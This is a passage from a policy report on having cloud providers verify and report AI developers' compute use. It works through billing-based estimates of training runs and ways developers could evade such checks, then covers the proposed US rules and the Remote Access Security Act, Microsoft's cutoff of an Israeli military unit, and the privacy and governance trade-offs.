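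- report high-risk customers to the government, for instance if the source of their money is unclear.

The government could then order the provider to pause or stop the service. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than controlling the sale of chips. A country can't take back a chip it has exported, but a provider can switch off a rented one at any time.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, divided the providers' work into four roles and assessed how feasible each one was:

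| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Guards the buildings, machines and network that hold a lab's models | Good against opportunistic thieves, but not against expert state hackers |
| Record keeping | Keeps details of customers and the computing they use | High, since providers already do this |
| Verification | Checks who the customer is and whether its reported computing matches its actual use | Likely for identity, the amount of computing and the general type of work, but not for training data or safety tests |
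| Enforcement | Refuses or stops service | High for a whole account, but not for a single model unless the provider can see the customer's code or data |

The case for verification is that governments otherwise have to rely on what labs report about themselves. If a lab declared that it would train several small models, its provider could compare this with the chips the lab uses, and tell the regulator only if it had good reason to suspect the declaration was false. Before supplying the chips for a very large training run, a provider could also ask for proof that the lab had notified the government.

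Heim and colleagues' scheme leaves out services that offer a ready-made model, such as Amazon Bedrock. It would make AWS check Anthropic, but not the banks that use Claude. It also wouldn't catch the disguised customers whom Anthropic accused of copying Claude, unless they rented enough chips to train their own models on Claude's answers.

### What the bill for a training run reveals

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Each rented chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but the training program achieves only 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data. The provider could estimate the size of the job like this:

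1. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
3. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours.
4. With 10,000 chips, the run takes about 6,900 hours, or 290 days.

At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million. A customer can't place such an order unnoticed, and Egan and Heim expected that the customer would normally have to negotiate with the provider's sales staff. They also suggested automatic warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which in this example would happen after about 145 and 231 days.

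A customer's bill shows how many chips they had, what type and for how long, but not how efficiently they used them. The provider therefore has to assume a utilisation rate. At 30 percent, the same 69 million chip-hours would produce 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. At 50 percent, they would produce 1.25 × 10²⁶.

The assumed speed of the chip matters just as much. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. With the faster chips in this example, about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator would therefore have to tell providers which chip speeds and utilisation rates to assume, or two providers could reach different conclusions about identical orders.

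Billing records can rule out a large training run more reliably than they can prove one. If a customer's total computing is well below 10²⁶ operations, it can't have trained a model above that threshold on the provider's machines. But a customer above the threshold might have trained ten smaller models or served a finished model to millions of users. Developers also run many experiments, and Egan and Heim estimated that their total computing could be two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer that used 69 million chip-hours might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

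For the largest labs, total computation now reveals little. A lab with a million chips of this speed, working at 40 percent utilisation, would pass 10²⁶ operations in about three days, whatever it used them for. Regulators already know that such a lab trains frontier models. The billing check would be more useful for finding a developer they hadn't heard of.

Providers can learn more from technical data they often already collect to keep their machines running. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A model that serves the public, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used such signals to tell AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy.

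That result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few types of equipment. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a provider that checked 200 large workloads would misjudge about ten. Heim and colleagues suggest asking the customer for an explanation when the software's classification is uncertain. A customer could also disguise its work by using the chips less efficiently, but on a $139 million run, a 20 percent loss of efficiency would cost it about $28 million.

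### Splitting the run or keeping it in-house

A developer that wanted to avoid the checks could spread its training over several providers. Bank customers use the same trick, called structuring, when they divide a large cash deposit into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. This is how the example would look with the 50 and 80 percent warnings:

| Where the developer trains | What each provider bills | Share of the threshold | Result |
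|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 69 million chip-hours | 100 percent | Both warnings, then a full check |
| Two providers, equally | 35 million chip-hours | 50 percent | The first warning at each, just as the run ends |
| Three providers, equally | 23 million chip-hours | 33 percent | No warning |
| Its own data centre | Nothing | None | No outside provider to give a warning |

Training with all three providers at once would be difficult because the chips need very fast connections to one another. The developer could instead rent 10,000 chips from the first provider for 96 days, then copy the partly trained model to the second and later to the third. If the developer also ran its experiments with these providers, each would see more computing than the table shows, probably enough to trigger the first warning.

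Heim and colleagues recommend that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total, since either measure would reveal 10,000 linked chips running at full speed for three months. The threshold for the rate would also have to be low enough to cover such a cluster. The 2023 order required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, ten times the 10¹⁹ that the 10,000 chips in this example could perform.

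The three providers could also compare their customer lists, but American competition law may restrict what rivals tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection, which lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Because the technique matches identities, it would miss a developer that used a different shell company with each provider, unless the providers had found out who owned those companies.

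Splitting a training run among providers is less practical for a much larger model. Heim and colleagues argue that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last. A developer using 10²⁷ operations would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and more than 20 to avoid the first warning. Few companies have enough chips for even one share of such a run. But this argument works only if regulators keep the threshold close to the size of the newest models, and if better algorithms don't let developers match those models with far less computing.

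Checks by cloud providers are weakest when a lab owns its data centre. Google runs its own cloud, so no independent supplier can compare its reports with billing records. SpaceXAI, which also rents chips to Anthropic, would have to check both itself and a rival. Egan and Heim thought the scheme might need to cover in-house computing and hardware suppliers.

For these cases, Heim and colleagues propose direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a register of chip sales. The register could show that a lab had bought 100,000 chips, which would give an inspector a reason to visit, but it couldn't show what the chips were being used for.

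### The American attempts at a law

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. He was concerned about hacking from rented American servers. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, providers would also have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train very large AI models. American developers had to report their own large training runs, but the order included no way to check their reports.

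The Commerce Department combined the two sets of duties in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the rule would mainly require providers to have a programme for identifying foreign customers and to report transactions that could help a foreign customer train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks.

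A provider couldn't avoid the reporting duty through deliberate ignorance. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that "knowledge" of a reportable transaction included awareness that one was highly probable, and that regulators could infer this awareness if a provider deliberately ignored the signs. A foreign company's order for 10,000 linked chips for 290 days might well have been enough to establish knowledge. A provider that supplied only a third of the computing for a training run could more plausibly have claimed not to know.

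Under the proposed rule, the Commerce Secretary would set the technical limits that determined which models the rule covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the Secretary could also exempt providers and restrict customers from particular foreign jurisdictions.

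The proposal imposed no duties, as Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* points out, and the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks also rested on Trump's 2021 order, so the department could probably still finalize them.

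Congress has since focused on a narrower problem. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has no authority to require a licence for such rentals. For nearly 20 years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that providing computing power isn't an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

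The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would extend the bureau's authority to remote use. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes the bill's main test, whether use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. The bureau would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses needed a licence. Providers would need to know who their customers were to apply a licence rule, though the bill wouldn't itself create a KYC scheme.

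Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act have pressed the Senate to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the bill "urgently needed" in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (20 February 2026). Another advocacy group, FDD Action, endorsed it in June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

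IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If the definition leaves out some kinds of rented computing, customers who want to avoid the rules will have a reason to use those kinds.

Egan and Heim warned against banning Chinese customers from American clouds altogether. A ban could push them towards Chinese chips or foreign hosts, and the US would lose the sales and the chance to see what they were doing. Egan and Heim preferred to require licences only when organisations already on the government's list of restricted companies wanted large amounts of computing. The House bill would let the bureau choose either approach.

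The Commerce proposal and the bill address foreign access to American computing, so neither would make a provider check an American lab. Egan and Heim also wanted to find dangerous models that developers were training in the United States.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military. No know-your-customer (KYC) law required it to do so, but the case shows how much a provider can learn about a customer without reading its files.

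After investigating with +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Guardian reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*, the collection was up to 8,000 terabytes and was held in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft had earlier said it had no evidence that the military had broken its terms.

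Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Smith (2025), told employees that the reviewers never opened the customer's content and used only Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions but continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

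Storage records can show that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data in a particular country, but not whether the data is phone calls, satellite pictures or backups. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with "information we could not access" because of Microsoft's privacy commitments. The journalists told Microsoft which customer to examine and what the data probably was, and Microsoft's records then made their account more credible.

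Some news reports overstated the finding. The Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek says the review had determined that the unit used Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance, but Smith claimed only to have found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

The outside law firm Covington & Burling later completed the review and reached the same findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that neither the firm nor Microsoft examined the contents of the military data. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies and a new anonymous channel for employees to report concerns.

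The channel could help, because a provider's employees may know things that managers at headquarters don't. The Decoder cites a report by the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough about how the defence ministry used its systems. A KYC scheme would depend on similar local staff to ask customers awkward questions and pass on the answers.

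Business records would work better for finding large training runs, because the amount of computing used is itself the evidence. A regulator could tell fairly reliably from the bill whether a customer had used 69 million chip-hours. To find out whether the customer was training the model to design weapons, the regulator would need an informant, the customer's cooperation or access to the content.

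### Customer privacy

The Commerce proposal would require identity checks on every foreign customer, even someone who rents one small server, which raises a serious privacy objection. Heim and colleagues report criticism that such a broad rule would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American providers' sales.

Their own proposal covers only the few companies that buy enough computing for frontier AI. The basic records come from billing, and European privacy law mainly protects people, not companies. But a large lab's computing use is a valuable secret, since competitors might infer from a sudden increase that a new model is on the way.

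Foreign customers also have reason to worry about what a government might later demand. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft figures that the US government used its foreign surveillance powers in 2022 to order access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. They suggest that providers could instead report the use of customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments. For example, a French lab's provider would report to France, which could share some of the information with Washington.

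Confidential computing, which some labs could also use to protect their weights on rented machines, might eventually let providers check customers in more detail. A customer could prove it had run a particular safety test without showing the provider its model or data. In 2024, developers had not fully demonstrated this in commercial use, so a law that relied on it would have been premature.

### Providers that invest in labs or compete with them

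A provider that owns part of a lab may not want to report that lab. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the two companies have close financial ties. This problem affects the labs the scheme most needs to cover, since the big cloud providers own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

A cloud provider that develops its own models could also misuse what a lab had to tell it about an upcoming training run. A law could let the lab send sensitive details directly to the regulator instead.

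Heim and colleagues propose licences for the providers themselves, spot checks, and possibly limits on the closest partnerships. The history of banking suggests such supervision would be necessary. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce American reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

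Strict supervision is expensive, though. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial companies spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A similar scheme for cloud computing would cover far fewer customers and should cost much less, but a small cloud company would find it harder than AWS to pay for lawyers and investigators, so rules meant to control AI labs could strengthen the largest providers.

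A cloud provider has a much weaker conflict of interest when it checks a developer it doesn't own. AWS has little reason, beyond the revenue it would lose, to protect an unknown company with suspicious funding. The scheme could work reasonably well for such customers even if the major labs needed direct government inspection.

### Moving to another provider or country

Customers can leave before a provider cuts them off. Unit 8200 appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first report, weeks before Microsoft acted, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to use AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military had confirmed the plan when GeekWire asked Amazon about it.

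An AI developer would probably find it harder to move, because it would need another provider with thousands of suitable chips to spare. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were large enough for a big training run. Most were American-owned, and only a minority held AI chips. A rule that covered American companies' foreign data centres would therefore leave developers with fewer alternatives.

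Over time, other countries could attract developers by requiring weaker checks, much as Ireland has attracted companies with low taxes. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. The United States and its allies could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that don't join.

That threat works only while those countries need American technology. It could also push them to other chipmakers sooner, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it might damage the US chip industry. The scheme would still have some value without a worldwide agreement, because a developer trying to evade it would lose time and might have to use worse machines.

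### Public power in private hands

A cloud provider that can stop a lab's training run has a power that people usually expect a public authority to hold. Smith told employees that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that it decides which services to offer, as any company does. But a lab could lose months of work if the provider decides wrongly, and the provider doesn't have to hold a hearing first.

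Cloud providers' contracts already give them much of this power, even without a government know-your-customer (KYC) scheme. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may use computing at a given scale, a clear division of roles between companies and government, and a way to appeal. A law with these features could protect labs more than they are protected now.

A legal duty for providers to cut off labs that break reporting rules could also give officials more power over the labs. Defense Secretary Hegseth's order against Anthropic failed partly because no law allowed it. With such a duty in place, a hostile official could instead accuse a lab of a violation, and providers might cut it off before any court had examined the claim.

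Lawmakers could reduce this risk by treating training and existing services differently. An agency might be able to pause a new training run for a few days on its own authority but need a judge's approval to extend the pause. Except in an emergency, it could also need a judge's approval before shutting down a model that customers already use. A wrongly accused lab would then lose some research time but could keep serving its customers while it appealed.
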